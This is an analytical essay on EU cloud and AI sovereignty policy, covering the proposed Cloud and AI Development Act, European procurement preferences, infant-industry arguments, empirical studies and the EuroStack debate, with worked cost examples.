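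Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European stack. They object that it treats dependence as a problem of information security and that its public-order threshold is too narrow. A school's learning platform or a city's library system would probably stay at level 1, even if every school and library in the country depended on the same American company. The criticism is fair if the Act's purpose is to create customers for European firms. The Commission would reply that it is trying to reduce particular risks, an aim that also makes the rule easier to defend if trading partners challenge it.

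AI companies would gain less than cloud companies. The sovereignty levels apply to cloud services, so a developer like Mistral would benefit mainly when it sells computing power or when buyers give bids credit for European technology. Buyers would have to include that credit in tenders for innovative AI systems, but it must remain "ancillary and not decisive". The Act also sets a goal of awarding at least 25% of public cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies, but these need not be European, and Mistral's revenue already makes it too large to count.

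The provision closest to a buyers' alliance would let the Commission purchase cloud services, software and AI systems for national authorities, or buy them wholesale and resell them. At least two member states would first have to sign an agreement with the Commission, and participants would pay fees to cover the costs. This would spare small authorities a complicated tender. However, public bodies often make joint purchases through framework contracts, which set the terms and a maximum value but may not oblige anyone to order. A supplier could not borrow much against a contract that guarantees no orders.

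The orders would not come soon either. The Act would apply one year after entering into force, and governments would have to complete their first assessments within that year. If it entered into force in mid-2027, which would be quick, some public bodies could still be moving their data in mid-2029. In mid-November 2026 the proposal was still before Parliament and the Council. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament wanted the law to strengthen Europe's control over essential technologies and help its technology companies grow. According to a European Parliament research briefing, several European groups support the Act, while the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

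### How much a preference is worth

The Public Procurement Act would replace three directives with a single regulation on public purchasing. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* reports that quality would have to count for at least 30% of a bid's score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts, unless the buyer explained why not. Buyers could count being European towards quality. The proposal does not name cloud or software, and whether the preference covers them would depend on later assessments of how open other countries' markets are. The Commission could also restrict bidders from countries that shut out European companies.

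Suppose a ministry awards bids up to 70 points for price and 30 for quality, and reserves 10 of the quality points for European suppliers. The 10 points are an assumption, because the proposal doesn't set a number. The lowest bid gets all 70 points for price, and every other bid gets 70 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

An American company bids €1 million, and a European company's offer is equally good in every other respect. The American bid scores 70 points before the other 20 quality points, which are the same for both. The European bid does as follows:

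| European bid | Points for price | With 10 points for being European | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 million | 70.0 | 80.0 | European |
| €1.10 million | 63.6 | 73.6 | European |
| €1.16 million | 60.3 | 70.3 | European |
| €1.17 million | 59.8 | 69.8 | American |
| €1.20 million | 58.3 | 68.3 | American |

The European company wins if it scores more than 60 points for price, so its bid must be less than 16.7% higher than the American one (70/60 ≈ 1.167). With 5 points for being European, the limit would be 7.7%, and with 20 points it would be 40%.

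Quality differences quickly reduce this advantage. If the American service scores 4 points more for its wider range of functions, the European bid has a net advantage of only 6 points and can be at most 9.4% more expensive without losing. A preference of this size would help a European host with a comparable product but would rarely be enough for one whose product was clearly worse. Under EuroStack's rule, the buyer would not score the American bid, so the European company could charge any price at which the buyer still considered it viable.

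The example also shows an ambiguity in the Cloud and AI Development Act's requirement that European credit not be decisive. At €1.10 million, the European company wins only because of the 10 points. If "not decisive" means that such points may never change the winner, they are useless. If it means only that they must carry less weight than price and other quality criteria, the ministry's scoring would be acceptable. Parliament and the Council could settle this with one sentence, which would matter more to suppliers than much of the rest of the article.

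### Contracts and national rules

Public buyers can already do part of this without a new law, as the Commission did in April 2026 when it set a minimum sovereignty level for its €180 million cloud tender and chose four European providers. The tender weakens EuroStack's claim that only a binding regulation will work, at least for a buyer with the Commission's lawyers and technical staff. A small town without such staff would find it much safer to follow an existing rule.

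Meyers compares the €180 million with agreements worth at least €10.8 billion, 60 times as much, between member states and the American cloud companies. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A preference for European suppliers could redirect far more money if it applied to the national contracts, which come up for renewal one by one.

Some national governments have acted before the EU. Since 2024, France has required its state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from foreign governments, and its security agency certifies suitable services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. The scheme limits any one non-European shareholder to 24% of a provider and all of them together to 39%, whereas EuroStack's rule about blocking minorities gives no precise figures. But the French rule is less strict than EuroStack's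 about foreign licences, since the agency has certified S3NS, the joint venture that runs Google's technology. Poland announced a sovereignty test for large government technology contracts in June 2026, according to The Next Web, and Caffarra and colleagues count Germany and the Netherlands among the countries that have begun to favour European suppliers.

National rules can bring orders years before an EU law does, but the orders may go to different companies. Meyers warns that earlier national schemes mostly led the largest countries to support their own cloud providers. The Cloud and AI Development Act would remove one barrier, since a company approved in Poland would not need a second approval in Spain. Governments would still choose the level for each activity, though the Commission could correct their choices. If France required level 4 for its hospitals and Ireland level 2, a supplier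 would face different requirements in each country for the same service.

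## Whether home preference builds strong firms or protects weak ones

A purchasing preference costs buyers money whenever the European offer is more expensive or worse, as with the ministry that could end up paying 16% more. As a growth policy, it makes sense only if the favoured firms later improve enough to make up for that cost. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A young industry may lose to established foreign rivals merely because it has had too little practice and too few customers to bring its costs down. If the state protects it for some years, it may become able to compete without protection.

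John Stuart Mill's test for such a policy was that the industry must eventually survive without help. Charles Francis Bastable, another nineteenth-century economist, added that the later gains must exceed the cost of the protection.

Suppose a group of public bodies buys cloud services from a European supplier that charges €15 million a year more than an American one. After five years the supplier has caught up, and from then on it charges €5 million a year less. Money now is worth more than money later, so at a discount rate of 5% a year the sums look like this:

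| Item | Value today |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of €15 million a year in years 1–5 | €64.9 million |
| Savings of €5 million a year for the next 15 years | €40.7 million |
| Savings of €5 million a year for ever | €78.4 million |

The supplier passes Mill's test either way, since it ends up cheaper than its rival. It passes Bastable's test only if the savings last about 36 years, which is too long to count on when Amazon's cloud business is only 20 years old. If the savings were €8 million a year, 15 years would be just enough.

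The example ignores security. Buyers would close the gap if they valued independence from American suppliers at about €2 million a year for all 20 years. But security is a different argument, because buyers can keep paying for it indefinitely, as they do for insurance, even if the supplier never becomes competitive. The Centre for European Reform observes that EuroStack has increasingly argued for value capture, meaning a larger European share of the profits from technology. Unlike the security argument, that one has to pass both tests.

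The case for home preference also has to explain why private investors would not pay for the learning period themselves if the supplier will be profitable later. One possible answer is that other firms get some of the benefits, for instance when engineers change jobs or rivals copy the connecting software. Another is that investors are too few or too cautious, which is plausible given Europe's shortage of growth capital.

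### What public contracts do for the firms that win them

Firms that win public contracts usually grow faster than firms that don't, but this is weak evidence that the contracts cause the growth, because better firms win more contracts. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) separates the two effects using the online auctions through which Brazil's federal government buys ordinary goods and services. Bidders undercut one another until the auction ends at a random moment that neither they nor the auctioneer knows in advance. Firms have to type in each bid by hand, so if two of them are trading bids in the last 30 seconds and end up less than 0.5% apart, luck decides which one is ahead when the auction ends.

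Ferraz and his co-authors studied over 47,000 firms and 6.5 million lots and found that winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth in that quarter by 2.2 percentage points, enough to lift a typical firm into the top 25% of firms by growth. The effect lasted at least two years, although most contracts ran for about one year. Winners entered more auctions, sold in more places and offered more products. The effect on firms under five years old was twice that on firms aged 5 to 15, and more than four times that on firms of 25 or older.

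A later version of the study found the same pattern. *Well-Designed Public Procurement Can Open Markets* (2025), an article from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that private sales grew as fast as total sales and that firms seem to have used the guaranteed income for machinery, stock and advertising. Ferraz, in a later summary of *Procuring Firm Growth*, adds that firms showed no sign of coming to depend on the state. This supports the case for the industry initiative, whose critics expect such dependence.

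Norway offers a closer parallel because it is rich and its researchers could pick out genuine start-ups. In *Do Temporary Demand Shocks have Long-Term Effects for Startups?*, Hvide and Meling (2019) compared start-ups that won road agency auctions, decided by lowest price, with those that came second. The average start-up's bid equalled about 25% of its previous year's sales. Several years after the work ended, the winners were more than 20% larger in sales and employment than the runners-up, and more profitable. As a check, they also compared second-placed with third-placed start-ups, neither of which had won a contract, and found no difference. In the published version (2023), about half of a contract's value passes into long-term sales.

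Mature firms got no lasting benefit, even when they were as small as the start-ups. This is a problem for EuroStack because a preference for European ownership makes no distinction by age. OVHcloud dates from 1999 and IONOS from the 1980s, and both are better placed to win a large hosting contract than a company founded last year. Software may differ from road building, since a cloud company of any age can spread its development costs over more customers as it grows. But if the Norwegian result carries over, a rule that sends most orders to established European companies will mainly raise their sales while the orders last.

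There is strong evidence that orders make young firms grow, but weaker evidence that they make firms better. Hvide and Meling found no change in productivity as economists usually measure it, though the winners later competed against more productive rivals and hired better managers. The firms in both countries won on price against other bidders, so neither study covers firms that would win only because of a preference. Neither study includes anything like an AI laboratory either. Brazilian auctions cover standard goods such as stationery, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Procuring Firm Growth* reports that the effect on retailers was almost twice that on manufacturers.

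A second Brazilian study, which IDB also describes, found that winning firms hired about 2% more people and paid 1–1.5% more. Nearby competitors in the same industry had to raise wages too, but their employment barely changed. Experienced AI engineers are much scarcer than shop assistants, so a sudden increase in European orders could raise their pay before it produced much additional software, and start-ups without orders would have to match the higher pay.

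### What Buy American has cost

EuroStack often cites the Buy American Act of 1933, which has been in force for more than 90 years. In *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024) used records of individual federal contracts to compare how much the government imports with how much private buyers import in the same industry. To separate the Act's effect from other possible obstacles, such as paperwork, they looked at purchases for use abroad, which the Act exempts. On their most cautious estimate, the Act accounts for about half of the barrier to foreign firms selling to the federal government.

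They then used a model of trade between industries and regions to estimate that, without the Act, the country would have 50,000–100,000 fewer manufacturing jobs. Each of those jobs costs $111,500–$137,700 in lost welfare. The government is raising the required American share of components from 50% to 75% by 2029, which would add about 41,300 jobs at $154,000–$237,800 each. The cost per job is higher partly because the stricter rule makes the government's own suppliers pay more for parts.

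These are manufacturing jobs, and other industries may lose jobs. *Made in Europe Requirements in Public Procurement* (Kapetanakis and Bechauf, 2026) cites a 2018 study estimating that abolishing the Act would bring a net gain of about 300,000 jobs economy-wide. It also reports that similar rules in Argentina greatly increased car production while metal and machinery output fell by 4–5%.

The infant-industry argument depends less on jobs than on whether protection helped firms learn. Bombardini and colleagues found little evidence that it did, because the Buy American Act is no stricter in industries where producing more would lower costs most. They estimated that a version perfectly matched to those industries would make Americans better off by $3.69 each, or a little over $1 billion in total, but would eliminate 13,700 jobs.

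That result is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the Act. It is weaker evidence about a narrow preference for digital services, because the Act covers goods, has no end date and never aimed at young industries. Cloud computing and AI also have higher fixed costs than most manufacturing, so their gains from scale could be larger than those in a model of factories.

### The precedents EuroStack cites

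The industry initiative prefers to cite cases where organised buyers created a market. Caffarra and colleagues describe ten in their paper on buyers' alliances, all of which they consider successes. The cases show what the buyers had to do, but because the list includes no failures, it cannot show how often the method fails.

NASA's commercial cargo programme is the most impressive example. In 2006 the agency needed companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station, and it chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. NASA had traditionally designed its own rockets and paid contractors their costs plus a fee. This time it let the companies own their designs and paid them fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones. When Rocketplane Kistler missed its targets, NASA stopped paying it and gave the remaining $175 million to a new competitor, Orbital Sciences. In 2008 NASA ordered 20 cargo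 flights from SpaceX and Orbital for about $3.5 billion, and both companies went on to deliver cargo to the station.

NASA did discriminate by nationality, since only American companies could apply. But it kept two suppliers, let a third fail, and knew exactly what it wanted. It also paid roughly $700 million towards development before any cargo flew, so the programme supported supply as well as demand. Caffarra and colleagues concede in a table that large government buyers of this kind mostly come with a broader programme of support.

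A European ministry could copy NASA's milestones and its use of a second supplier, but the rest would be harder. NASA was replacing its own space shuttle, so it didn't have to win over satisfied users of a rival product. The failure of an email company can also stop a hospital from working that day, whereas the failure of a rocket company only delayed a shipment.

Facebook started the Open Compute Project in 2011 because it was unhappy with the expensive standard servers that companies such as HP, Dell and IBM sold. It published its own simpler designs, other large buyers joined, and manufacturers could then compete to build the same machine. This is a convincing example of buyers breaking a lock-in, and it got them cheaper servers. However, the manufacturers that gained most, Quanta, Wiwynn and Foxconn, were all Taiwanese, and their margins were thin. An open standard makes it easier to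 leave a supplier, but it cannot ensure that the customer chooses a European one.

The O-RAN Alliance is an even stranger precedent for a European industrial policy. Telephone companies including Deutsche Telekom, AT&T and China Mobile set common interfaces for mobile network equipment so that they could mix parts from different makers. They wanted to weaken the hold of Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and the last two are among Europe's strongest technology companies. The newcomers have struggled. Caffarra and colleagues name Mavenir and Altiostar as examples of the new ecosystem, but the Japanese company Rakuten bought Altiostar in 2021, and Mavenir had to restructure its debts in 2025. When AT&T placed an order for open equipment worth up to $14 billion in 2023, it chose Ericsson. The alliance may still have improved the operators' bargaining position, but it has mostly disappointed as a way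 of turning small suppliers into large ones.

Frontier is a fund of more than $1 billion from companies including Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify and Meta. It promises to pay start-ups to remove carbon dioxide from the air, at prices that can exceed $600 a tonne, in the hope that costs fall below $100. The start-ups can show these contracts to investors. Frontier's members have few cheaper alternatives, because hardly anyone else sells the product. A bank that needs file storage can easily compare prices, and its shareholders will ask why it pays more for a European supplier. Advance purchases would suit a product that nobody yet offers, such as a medical AI system that works entirely on encrypted records.

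The American hospital purchasing groups on the same list get less attention but are a better comparison. Drug companies are reluctant to launch cheaper copies of expensive biological medicines, because the original maker will fight them in court and on price. A purchasing group can ask its hospitals to commit, say, 90% of their orders to one copy, which makes the launch worthwhile. The product is close to the original, the buyers save money, and the commitment is firm. EuroStack's alliances, by contrast, would begin with non-binding promises and might ask members to pay more.

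### Two German administrations that left Microsoft

Munich, the best-known European case of a public body leaving American software, later returned to it. The city council voted in 2003 to replace Windows and Microsoft Office with Linux, a free operating system, and open-source office programs. By 2013 the city had moved about 15,000 computers. It calculated that this had cost about €23 million, compared with €34 million for staying with Microsoft. A Hewlett-Packard study commissioned by Microsoft reached the opposite conclusion. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an expected cost of around €50 million for the desktop computers.

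Supporters of Munich's Linux project blame politics, since a new mayor disliked the system and Microsoft had just moved its German headquarters into the city. Staff did complain, especially about exchanging documents with other authorities that still used Microsoft's formats. Consultants who examined the city's computing in 2016 traced many of the problems to its scattered IT departments rather than to Linux. All three explanations are compatible. Munich had built much of the system itself, so its spending did not create a supplier with a product to sell to other cities, and no other big German city followed.

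The German state of Schleswig-Holstein began changing the software at about 30,000 workplaces in 2024. It replaced the office programs and email before the operating system, so employees did not have to learn everything at once. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to software from the German company Open-Xchange. Courts and other offices complained about disruption. In December 2025 the state's digital ministry reported that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to the free office suite LibreOffice. It expected the state to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year.

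By the ministry's own figures, the change pays for itself within months, but those figures probably leave out most of the time employees lose. If 30,000 people each lose ten hours at €50 an hour, the loss is €15 million, equal to a year's saving. The change would still be worthwhile if the loss happened once and the saving recurred.

The saving is a drawback for the growth argument, because Schleswig-Holstein keeps most of the money it no longer pays Microsoft instead of spending it with European companies. Taxpayers gain, but the European suppliers get much less business than Microsoft lost. A migration that is cheap for the buyer passes Bastable's test almost at once but contributes little to building a large European software company.

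### How protection can preserve weak firms

Supplier entrenchment means that a protected supplier keeps its orders even though it is more expensive or worse than its rivals. Bertram, Barth and colleagues (2026) support European preferences in principle, but they warn in *Strategic use of European Preference Criteria*, written for the German think tank ZOE Institute, that badly designed ones weaken the incentive to innovate and lock in inefficient firms.

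Suppose three companies can run a city's data storage for a year. The work would cost an American company €100,000, a European company called Alba €110,000 and another European company, Borea, €130,000. Each knows roughly what the others' costs are and bids only as low as it must.

| Rule | Winner | Price the city pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | American company | Just under €110,000 |
| Foreign bids count as 15% higher | Alba | Just under €115,000 |
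| European companies only | Alba | Just under €130,000 |

Alba wins under either form of preference. Excluding the American company costs the city another €15,000, because Alba then has only Borea to beat. It also removes the pressure that Mill's test depends on. If the American company cuts its costs to €90,000, the 15% rule counts its bid as €103,500, and Alba has to become more efficient or lose. Under exclusion, the same cut would put no pressure on Alba. Alba might spend the extra profit on research, as a defender of exclusion could argue, but nothing obliges it to.

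The danger is greatest where few firms bid. Kapetanakis and Bechauf report that two-thirds of tenders in the EU attract three bids or fewer. They also note that China, India and Canada mostly favour domestic bids in scoring rather than excluding foreign ones, and accept premiums of 10–20%. Canada gives its own suppliers a notional 10% discount. Its separate rule on Canadian materials does not apply if they would raise a project's cost by more than 25%. EuroStack's ownership rule has no such cost limit.

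Preference also fails when something other than foreign competition keeps European firms out. Bilal and Karaki's *Strategic procurement in Global Europe* examines projects that the EU finances abroad. In Ukraine, European companies stayed away mainly because of the danger and the cost of sending staff, so excluding their rivals did not bring them in. A cloud company that cannot hire enough engineers would be in a similar position at home. Bertram and colleagues would leave shortages of skills, infrastructure or inputs to other policies, and would consider a preference only for obstacles it can address, such as weak or unsteady demand, unfair foreign competition, limited production capacity or costs that fall with scale.

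The case for home preference therefore varies greatly across the layers of the stack. European hosting and office software already exist, and their providers could plausibly meet Mill's condition of eventually competing without protection. Meyers doubts that Europe could offer competitive options across the whole stack, and notes that countries attempting this, such as China, have needed massive subsidies as well as the exclusion of foreign suppliers.

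### Caffarra's replies

In February 2026 Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, criticized the coming Industrial Accelerator Act under the slogan "Made With Europe, not Made in Europe". It argued that industrial policy should focus on areas where Europe can compete, and that local content requirements would raise costs and offend partners such as Japan. It pointed out that Korean firms had built four-fifths of the EU's battery cell manufacturing capacity, as an example of what foreign companies contribute.

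In *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts*, Caffarra called this "neoliberal ideology" and accused Bruegel of helping the hyperscalers. Caffarra gives no evidence that the hyperscalers influenced the article, and whether Bruegel's argument is right doesn't depend on who likes it. But Caffarra also makes several substantive points.

One argument is that Europe is no stricter about trade rules than anyone else. Caffarra quotes Beth Baltzan, a former adviser to the US Trade Representative, who cites an estimate that the EU fully complied with fewer than 40% of the WTO rulings against it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the EU would never break the rules, but it doesn't affect the cost of retaliation, which falls on exporters such as SAP.

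Caffarra thinks the Chips Act failed because policymakers financed huge factories without asking who would buy the chips. Intel's cancelled plant in Magdeburg supports her view and is a good argument against subsidies that ignore demand, but it doesn't show that a guaranteed customer would have made the factory competitive. Mill's test, whether an industry can eventually survive without help, applies to guaranteed customers as well as subsidies.

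Caffarra's best reply to the charge that preference entrenches weak firms is that it would cover only part of the market. A European cloud company that won a tenth of its business through preference would still have to win the rest against Amazon and Microsoft, and would lose it if it became lazy. This is convincing for companies that sell widely to private customers. A supplier that depends mainly on government contracts would face much less pressure, and EuroStack's ownership test applies to those contracts.

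Caffarra also denies that American products are uniformly better and says their makers exploit customers who cannot leave. The price rises at contract renewal support the claim of exploitation. If a given American product is not better, its European rival needs open competition and help with switching customers over more than it needs protection, and it should rarely need a 15% preference to win.

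### The objection from the left

Some critics want Europe to depend less on American companies but reject EuroStack's remedy. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, told Tech Policy Press (*Europe tried to take control of its digital stack in 2025*) that if European firms merely replaced American ones and did the same thing, "we’ll be slightly better off, but it won’t be enough". Aline Blankertz, who works on competition policy, has also opposed subsidising national champions, companies that governments pick and help to grow large.

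These critics worry about what happens if the policy works. A European company that controlled a country's office software would have the same reasons as Microsoft to bundle products and raise prices, and its shareholders would expect it to. Complaints from SAP's customers suggest that this fear has some basis. The company might also lose its independence. Microsoft bought a small stake in Mistral in 2024 and began selling its models. If Mistral's founders sold the company, a government that had supported it with large orders could hardly demand the money back.

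Rikap (2024), in *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet*, criticises the Commission's AI plans and asks for a programme that puts the public interest before competitiveness. By her count, those plans set aside €3.3 billion for supercomputers and related services up to 2027, and €0.5 billion for encouraging the use of AI. Caffarra would agree that this neglects users, but her remedy would be paying customers, whereas Rikap would have the public sector lead.

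A public supplier can become entrenched too, as in Munich, where the city ended up maintaining software that nobody else used. NASA's programme worked because several companies tried different designs at their own risk, and a government that designs its own products would lose that. Rikap's objection is strongest against a preference that leaves one winner. It is weaker if a city can choose among four European email companies, because none of them can behave like Microsoft for long.

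### Preferences that can end

Much therefore depends on details that the slogan "Buy European" leaves open.

A buyer can preserve competition by splitting a large contract between two suppliers, as NASA did, and by accepting foreign bids at a handicap. The foreign bid then limits the price and shows how far behind the European supplier is. Excluding foreign bids makes sense for the few uses where foreign control is itself the danger, but the buyer should still insist on at least two European bidders. Splitting the contract raises unit costs, because each supplier must recover its fixed costs from a smaller order.

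Bertram and colleagues recommend that government support have expiry dates and regular reviews, and that it go to a technology rather than to the companies that currently supply it. A preference can expire without cutting short the contracts that banks lend against. For example, a government could announce a handicap on foreign bids of 15% for contracts signed in the first three years, 10% in the next three and 5% in the three after that, before ending it. A supplier that signed a five-year contract in the third year would keep its income until the eighth, when it would have only a 5% advantage in bidding for new work. The schedule would also favour young firms, because they have the most room to improve. Governments often extend such programmes when the favoured companies plead for more time, so the end date should be written into the law.

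Open standards, meaning common formats and interfaces, let a newcomer replace part of a system, which protects the city from European as well as American lock-in. The Open Compute Project suggests that they do this very well. They also let foreign companies compete for the same work, so they won't help a government that also wants its orders to go to European firms.

**Exit clauses.** EuroStack's test already covers documentation and the fees for moving data out. A contract could also let the buyer pay for results in stages, leave after repeated failures, and withhold some of the money until the supplier has shown in a trial that another company can run the service. Lenders will accept such terms if the contract's continuation depends on the supplier's performance. If the buyer could cancel at will, the order would be worthless as security for a loan.

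Governments would also have to publish the results. If the best European bid for hosting is 14% above the best American one in 2028, 9% in 2031 and 3% in 2034, European hosts are catching up on price. If the gap is still 14% in 2034, buyers are paying the extra only for independence, and they can decide whether it is worth that much.

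## Whether the programmes duplicate effort

Critics of EuroStack use the word "duplication" for two separate complaints. The first is that Europe would be paying to build something it could already rent, which can look like a waste of money even if a European supplier catches up on price. The second is that the EU and its member states keep funding the same kind of project twice. Europe could have the second problem without the first if it bought all its cloud services from Amazon but still ran three competing research programmes.

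### Paying again for American services

The best-known estimate of the cost of matching the American suppliers comes from the think tank ECIPE. In *The EU's Trillion Dollar Gap in ICT and Cloud Computing Capacities*, Bauer, Erixon and Pandya (2024) calculated that five American companies invested $1.36 trillion more in cloud and other digital technology than twelve European ones between 2005 and 2022. To catch up, European companies would have to invest an extra $157 billion a year by 2030, $349 billion by 2040 and $1.2 trillion by 2050.

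The American five are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner), IBM and Oracle. The European twelve include SAP and OVHcloud, but also telephone companies such as Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica. Because phone networks are expensive, the European group actually spent more on buildings and equipment:

| 2005–2022, $ billion | Five American companies | Twelve European companies |
|---|---|---|
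| All capital spending | 664 | 835 |
| Share counted as cloud and digital | 90% | 10% |
| Capital spending counted | 597 | 83 |
| Estimated research and development | 986 | 138 |
| Total | 1,583 | 221 |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the second row. Bauer and colleagues took the 90% from an Amazon annual report. The 10% is European providers' share of Europe's cloud market, not how companies divide their investment. Phone networks are digital infrastructure too. If 90% of both groups' capital spending counted, the European total would be $750 billion, more than the American one.

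For cloud computing alone, 10% is more reasonable, but then 90% is too high for the American firms. Bauer and colleagues write that €1.2 billion is about 4% of what Amazon's cloud business invested in 2022, which implies a total of about €30 billion. Their 90% rule puts that total at $57 billion, nearly twice as much.

They estimated research spending, which many companies did not report, at about 165% of the capital spending counted, the average across both groups. The American companies' average was 139%. The average for the three European companies with full figures was 571%, but all three, SAP, Dassault Systèmes and Nokia, do far more research than a phone company. Using each group's own average would reduce the gap to about $870 billion.

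The American lead is still very large. In 2022 the five American companies reported $151 billion of research spending, while the European companies that published a figure together reported less than $18 billion. But the $1.36 trillion is a rough guess and could easily be several hundred billion dollars too high.

### What the yearly figures would buy

Bauer and colleagues calculated the yearly amounts by projecting American investment into the future and taking 22% of it, because the EU produces about 22% of world GDP. These amounts are the cost of matching the American companies across the entire European market. The projection also implies that by 2050 the American companies would be investing about $5.5 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of today's US economy.

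Bauer and colleagues put the 2050 amount at 6.4% of the EU's GDP, but they divided it by present GDP. If the EU's economy grew by 3% a year, including inflation, the amount would be about 3% of its 2050 GDP. However, American spending on AI has risen so steeply since 2022 that the figure for 2030 may be too low.

In *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, Bauer applied these numbers to the industry initiative as the cost of closing the gap through a Buy European rule, but the initiative has not proposed closing it. In *Escape Forward*, Caffarra lists "wasteful duplicative investment" among the slogans of the hyperscalers' allies and says the aim is to create alternatives, not to replace the whole stack. The estimate is a reasonable objection to full replacement, but it does not measure the cost of what EuroStack asks for.

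A smaller goal would not be proportionally cheaper, though. Suppose European suppliers wanted to serve a fifth of the market in 2030. About $59 billion of the $157 billion is for equipment and $98 billion for research, going by the ratio in the study. A fifth of the customers need about a fifth of the machines, or $12 billion, but software costs much the same to write for one customer as for a thousand. The yearly cost could be anywhere from $31 billion, if research spending shrank in proportion, to $110 billion, if it did not shrink at all. Using open-source software and offering a narrower range of services would bring the cost closer to the lower figure.

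Bauer also cites an ECIPE estimate that broad restrictions on technology purchasing could cost the EU €610 billion a year. That is about one and a half times the €400 billion that Asterès estimates EU companies spend each year on cloud services and software from all suppliers. Software is often worth more to buyers than its price, so a loss that large is possible, but only if buyers who lost their American suppliers found almost nothing useful to replace them. A rule that covered only some public buyers, with exceptions where no European product is good enough, could not cause a loss that large.

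Bauer accuses EuroStack's supporters of hypocrisy because they themselves use Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, American payment services and Zoom. This is embarrassing for them, but it is evidence for both sides. It confirms EuroStack's complaint that American products are hard to avoid, and it suggests that even highly motivated buyers find the European substitutes inadequate.

Much of the investment would not duplicate anything, because the data centres do not exist yet. Implement Consulting Group, in a study made with Google Cloud, estimated that Europe needs about €400 billion of cloud investment. If OVHcloud builds a data centre that Google would otherwise have built, it costs Europe nothing extra, provided that it is equally efficient. European companies have begun to invest on their own. Copenhagen Economics (2026) counts more than €45 billion in announced projects, including €20 billion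 from SAP, €11 billion from Schwarz Group and €8.5 billion from Nebius. That is slightly more than the American cloud companies invest in Europe in a year.

### The advantage of in-house services

Whether European data centres can match the hyperscalers' efficiency matters more than how much they would cost. Zach Meyers argued in CEPA's online journal that the hyperscalers built their computing capacity for their own worldwide services and rented out the excess, with each additional customer costing them little to serve. Few European companies can do the same, because Europe has no technology services of that size.

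The data centre in the earlier example costs €30 million a year over its life. If outside customers fill half of it, each percentage point of capacity in use costs €600,000 a year. If a hyperscaler owns the data centre and its own search engine or video service raises use to 80%, the cost falls to €375,000. The hyperscaler can then charge over a third less than a European rival with identical machines.

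The long-term contracts that Caffarra recommends would also fill European data centres, if enough customers signed. European companies can find in-house uses for them too, as Schwarz Group does with its supermarkets and Mistral plans to do by training models at night. The disadvantage is therefore serious but can be reduced. It is smallest for steady work, such as hosting a town's records, and largest for services with sharp peaks in demand, which leave machines idle the rest of the time.

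### A second supplier as insurance

Berjon and colleagues' January 2025 pitch listed redundancy and resilience among EuroStack's goals, which amounts to a defence of some duplication. Paying for a second supplier can be sensible even if it is never cheaper than the first, just as an emergency generator is not wasteful in a hospital connected to the grid.

Suppose a hospital group spends €10 million a year on an American cloud, and keeping its most important systems ready to run with a European supplier would cost another €1 million a year. Losing the American service without a replacement would cost it €50 million. The annual risk at which the second supplier pays for itself depends on how well the replacement works:

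| What happens after a cut-off | Loss avoided | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| The second supplier takes over at once | €50 million | 2.0% |
| It takes over, but slowly | €30 million | 3.3% |
| It takes over slowly, and there is an even chance that the same order stops it too | €15 million on average | 6.7% |

The last row matters most for policy. A European company that licenses American software, or cannot run without updates from the United States, may fail at the same time as the service it is meant to replace, which would make it a poor backup. As with the shared recovery package, the hospital also needs current data at the second supplier and some practice in switching. The argument assumes that no cheaper precaution would work as well, but for an AI model, storing open weights may be enough.

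Nobody knows the risk of losing an entire cloud. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 shows that it is not zero, but one case that affected two products for several weeks is a poor basis for an estimate. The second supplier is also useful without a crisis. If the hospital avoids a 10% price increase on its American contract by threatening to leave, it has recovered its €1 million.

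The insurance argument therefore justifies spare European capacity for hospitals, payments and government records, but not copying every service that Amazon sells.

### Fifteen years of building programmes

The complaint that European programmes repeat one another has a longer record behind it.

| Programme | Start | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromède | 2009 | €150 million from the French state | Two clouds, neither of which survived as an independent company |
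| Gaia-X | 2019 | Members' fees and separate national grants | Common rules, little effect on the market |
| EU chip strategy | 2013 | At least €8.9 billion planned from EU and national budgets | More production, but a smaller world share |
| Joint cloud project (IPCEI-CIS) | 2023 | Up to €1.2 billion in state aid over eight years | Still running |
| Chips Act | 2022 | €43 billion hoped for, mostly national | Forecast to miss its main target |
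| AI factories | 2024 | €750 million at first | 19 sites |
| AI gigafactories | 2026 | At least €4–5 billion per site, public and private | Call for bids |

Andromède is the clearest case of duplication. France wanted a national cloud, but the companies involved could not agree, and in 2012 the state invested in two rival ones. Orange and the defence company Thales founded Cloudwatt, while the telephone company SFR and the computer maker Bull founded Numergy. Both offered much the same service to the same French customers. Orange took over Cloudwatt and closed it in 2020, and SFR absorbed Numergy. OVH, which had no part in the scheme, outgrew them both. EuroStack's supporters can fairly cite the case as well, because the state bought shares in both clouds but did not place orders large enough to sustain even one.

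Gaia-X was meant to avoid that mistake. Germany proposed it in 2019 and France soon joined. Its members would agree on rules and interfaces that let customers combine services from many suppliers, rather than build a cloud. Gaia-X let Amazon, Microsoft and Google join, which caused lasting quarrels. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021 under Yann Lechelle, who now sits on the EuroStack foundation's board. Meyers concludes that Gaia-X has achieved little.

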